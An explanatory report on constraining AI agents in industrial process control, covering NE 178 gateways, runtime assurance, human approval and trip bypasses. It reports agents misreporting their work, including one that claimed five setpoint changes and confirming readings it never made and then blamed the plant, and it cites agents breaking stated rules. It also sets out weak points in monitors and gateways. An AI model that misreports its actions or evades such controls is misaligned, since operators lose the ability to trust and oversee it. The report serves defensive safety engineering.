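A gateway offers a more controlled way back into the plant's control system, because it checks each outside request against fixed rules and passes on only those that comply. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has published a recommendation for such gateways called NE 178, or "verification of request". The recommendation is part of a wider design in which the existing control system stays as it is, data leaves through a diode, and any request to change something must enter through the gateway.

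Zhao and colleagues built a gateway with the six steps of NE 178:

1. The gateway checks who sent the request and whether that sender may change that piece of equipment.
2. It checks that the request is complete.
3. It translates the request into specific settings on the controller, and rejects it if no translation rule exists.
4. It puts the request in a queue.
5. It checks whether the plant is ready, for example whether the equipment is idle, no warnings are active and the necessary staff are present.
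6. It calculates the new values, checks them against the permitted ranges and sends them to the controller.

The gateway rejects a whole request if any setting in it fails a check. This matters on the mixer, where a higher feed rate may be safe only with more cooling.

The plant's owner writes the rules, according to *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024), which relies on an account of the draft recommendation. The sender does not need to know how the plant is built. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* adds that the gateway reports a request's status without revealing the plant's internal details, which gives an attacker less to learn from refusals.

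In a laboratory test, Zhao and colleagues' gateway accepted a request to run a stirrer at 700 revolutions per minute. It also handled seven invalid cases correctly and logged a reason for each. These cases included a user without permission to change that motor, the absence of a required staff member and a value outside the permitted range. People sent the requests by hand, so the test does not show how the gateway would perform if an agent sent hundreds of requests or kept trying variations. According to Zhao and colleagues, industry has not yet fully put NE 178 into practice, although ABB and Emerson sell proprietary systems of this type.

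In the laboratory design, an optimisation program installed on the gateway itself counts as trusted and skips the identity check. A plant that installed its agent there would lose the first of the six protections.

A fixed range is also a crude rule because it always allows the cooling valve to close, even when the feed is running and closing the valve would be dangerous. Pakala and Diedrich's demonstration, a simulated water tank, uses a rule that depends on the state of the plant. The gateway lets an outside program shut the inlet valve only if the water level is above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. A similar rule for the mixer could block the cooling valve from closing until the feed has stopped. The gateway can still protect only against dangers that engineers anticipated and wrote rules for.

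### One request through a gateway

Suppose the mixer's feed is running at 100 litres a minute and the agent asks to raise it to 110. The rules below take their steps from NE 178 and their rate limits from *Narrow and Deep*, the study of an agent on a real air-drying plant. They also add an expiry time.

| Check | Rule on the mixer | Result for this request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own certificate and may request only feed changes | Passed |
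| Translation | "Feed rate" leads to one setpoint, and no rule leads to the pressure trip | Passed |
| Expiry | The gateway discards requests older than 60 seconds | Passed at 12 seconds |
| Plant state | The mixer is in automatic mode, with no active trip, bypass or lock, and no operator has changed a setting in the last 10 minutes | Passed |
| Range | The feed must stay between 40 and 120 litres a minute | Passed |
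| Rate limit | The feed may change by 5 litres a minute per request and by 10 in any hour | Refused, because the step is 10 |
| Log | The gateway records the request, the result and the agent's identity | Refusal recorded |

If the agent then asks for 105, the gateway sends the new value to the controller, reads it back to confirm the change and records both. A request to reset the pressure trip would fail at translation, however good the agent's reasons were. The hourly limit is there because several small changes can together cause a trip, as happened in one of the simulated plants when a model made five changes that were each acceptable alone.

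The expiry time prevents an old request from taking effect in new conditions. In Zhao and colleagues' design, the queue survives a power failure, and the gateway calculates a relative change, such as "30% more", only after the request leaves the queue. An agent that received no answer might send the same request again, and if both went through, the feed would rise by 69% (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). The range check would catch this only if the result was above the maximum, so it is better to require an absolute value and a short expiry.

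*Narrow and Deep* reports 14 live runs in which agents sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. The researchers had told the agents the goal but not the limits, so the refusals are not evidence of disobedience. Eleven of the refusals concerned a chilled-water setpoint that the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with another one. A competent agent may therefore try to exceed its permissions because it understands the plant. Even with these limits, 12 of the 14 runs reached their target.

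The log has to come from the gateway, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In at least four of the runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no command for more than three hours, but in that time it reported five changes and gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When it saw that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant.

CISA and its partners advise plants to log an AI under an identity separate from ordinary user and machine accounts. Investigators can then tell the agent's commands from a supervisor's, and the plant can block the agent's access without locking out staff.

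### Runtime assurance

A gateway of this kind checks each request when it arrives. Runtime assurance instead monitors the process continuously and takes control away from a complex controller before that controller can cause an accident. In its basic form, a monitor switches between the complex controller and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system works this way, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

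The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot brake in time. For a vehicle with maximum braking *a* at a distance *d* from an obstacle, the highest safe speed is √(2*ad*). A driverless truck that can brake at 1 metre per second squared must therefore travel no faster than 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the mixer.

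The same approach works for pressure. Suppose the mixer's pressure must not exceed 6 bar, and the backup controller shuts the feed while keeping the cooling and the blades on. Unreacted liquid keeps the pressure rising for two more minutes, at a rate that falls steadily to zero. If the pressure is rising at *r* bar a minute when the feed shuts, it rises another *r* bar before levelling off.

The monitor checks once a minute. It would apply the test described in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), which predicts the state one step ahead under the requested command and passes the command on only if that state is still safe. If the pressure is now *p*, it will be *p* + *r* at the next check. If the backup took over then, the pressure would peak at *p* + 2*r*, so the monitor can accept the agent's command only if *p* + 2*r* ≤ 6.

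At 5 bar, the monitor allows a command that raises the pressure by 0.4 bar a minute, because the pressure would peak at 5.8 bar. If a command would raise it by 0.6 bar a minute, the peak would be 6.2 bar, so the monitor rejects the command and immediately hands control to the backup. This happens a minute before the pressure could have reached 5.6 bar. A simple limit at 5.9 bar would have acted too late.

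The monitor is useful for AI mainly because it does not depend on how the complex controller works. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup once and do not have to do it again when a vendor retrains the agent. This removes much of the difficulty of proving an agent reliable by testing.

But the guarantee depends on the model of the plant. If a new recipe leaves more unreacted liquid in the vessel, the pressure may rise by 2*r* after the feed shuts instead of *r*, and the monitor will switch too late. Engineers can allow for such errors with a wider margin, but the monitor will then interrupt the agent more often. The equipment also needs a backup action that is always available. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup might be to fly in a safe circle. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller, even with runtime assurance.

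Designers must also choose when the complex controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the state is safe again. On the mixer, the agent could then raise the feed, lose control and regain it every few minutes. A latched system leaves the backup in charge until a set condition is met, and the plant can require a person to decide when to return control. The plant should keep the separate pressure trip in either case, because the monitor may have a faulty sensor.

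### Approval by a person

NE 178 and the joint guidance differ on how much people should be involved. According to Pakala and Diedrich, NE 178 tells plants to try to automate checking whether they are ready, without human involvement. CISA and its partners want plants to limit AI control that has no person in the loop. Both can be right, because fixed rules suit small feed changes, while a reset depends on knowledge the gateway may not have, such as why the pressure rose.

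Approval becomes routine, which weakens it as a safeguard. If the agent sends an operator 200 requests in an eight-hour shift, the operator has at most 2.4 minutes for each on average. Most of the requests will be correct, so the operator learns that approving them is nearly always right, and automation bias makes the rare wrong one harder to notice.

The most useful remedy is to send the operator fewer requests. If the gateway handled 195 of the 200 by fixed rules, the operator would have time to investigate the other five. If equipment is safe when stopped, the agent should not have to wait for approval to stop it. A reset request should count as refused if the operator does not respond. Approval should cover only the exact action shown on the screen and expire after a few minutes. Otherwise, an operator might approve a reset at 5 bar and the agent might carry it out at 5.9 bar.

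The person also needs evidence that did not come through the agent. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For the mixer, the approval screen could require the operator to enter the pressure from a separate gauge instead of clicking a button. The gateway would reject the reset if the number did not match the transmitter's reading. This takes longer, which is acceptable for a few resets a month but not for 200 requests a shift.

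A second approver helps only if that person checks the request separately. If two people each independently catch 90% of wrong requests, 1 in 100 of those requests gets through. If the second person approves without checking, as with Formosa's two keys at Delaware City, 1 in 10 still gets through. The second person should therefore check something different, such as the vessel itself while the first person checks the instruments.

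A plant can also measure how carefully people check requests by occasionally inserting a wrong one that the gateway will block even if someone approves it. If an operator catches 30 in a row, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 10 for their miss rate, at 95% confidence. The result is misleading if the operator can recognise the tests.

### Managing a bypass

A bypass of the mixer's pressure trip combines several of these limits. The current edition of IEC 61511, from 2016, requires someone to authorise each bypass, sets conditions on how long it may last and requires compensating measures to keep the process safe in the meantime. The plant must also record the bypass. An agent could help with most of this without permission to start a bypass.

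| Stage | What people and conventional equipment do | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | A responsible person approves the bypass, and a key or password enables it | Draft the request and check for other bypasses on the same vessel |
| Compensate | A worker watches a separate gauge and can shut the feed by hand | Compare other readings and warn if the pressure is rising |
| Limit the time | A timer raises an alarm and then ends the bypass | Warn the crew early if the work is running late |
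| Restore | A technician reconnects and tests the trip | Compare the transmitter with the separate gauge and request the end of the bypass |
| Record | The controller logs when the bypass starts and ends | Look for bypasses that have no matching paperwork |

Forgotten bypasses are dangerous, so it is worth tracking how long each one lasts. Suppose technicians bypass the SIL 2 trip once a year for eight hours. With one pressure rise every two years and no compensating measures, the average time between unprotected rises falls from 400 years to about 340. If they forget to end the bypass and it lasts a week, the average falls to about 83 years. A timer can prevent this without AI, so an agent's main contribution would be to detect problems that a timer cannot, such as a repair taking longer than planned or two bypasses that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

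Only a person should be able to extend a bypass, after checking that the compensating measures are still in place. An agent with that ability might keep extending the bypass to avoid interrupting production, as people in effect did at Bayer's plant.

Letting the agent end a bypass is less risky because ending it restores protection, but it can still go wrong. If a technician is applying a test pressure to the transmitter when the bypass ends, the trip will shut the feed valve and the plant may lose a batch. If the technician has closed the small valve between the vessel and the transmitter and forgotten to reopen it, the trip will appear to be back in service while the transmitter reads a trapped, normal pressure. The agent should therefore request the end of the bypass, and the controller should end it only if the technician confirms and the two gauges agree. If the time runs out before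 the technician confirms, the plant should shut the feed instead of leaving the trip disabled.

### Written instructions

A written instruction is the weakest limit because it works only if the agent follows it. In Vaid's programming experiments, many agents broke a rule stated plainly in their instructions. A language model also receives an instruction such as "never reset a trip without approval" as text, along with shift notes and messages that may contradict it.

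Instructions are still useful. If the agents in *Narrow and Deep* had been told which setpoint they could change and by how much, they would probably have sent fewer commands that the safety layer refused. Fewer refusals would make the remaining ones more informative, since a sudden series of them could mean that the agent had misread the plant or that someone was manipulating it. That study's software stopped a run after five refusals in a row. The mixer's gateway could do the same and disconnect the agent until a person had looked at the log. Engineers should write the instructions carefully, but assess the mixer's safety as if the agent will ignore them.
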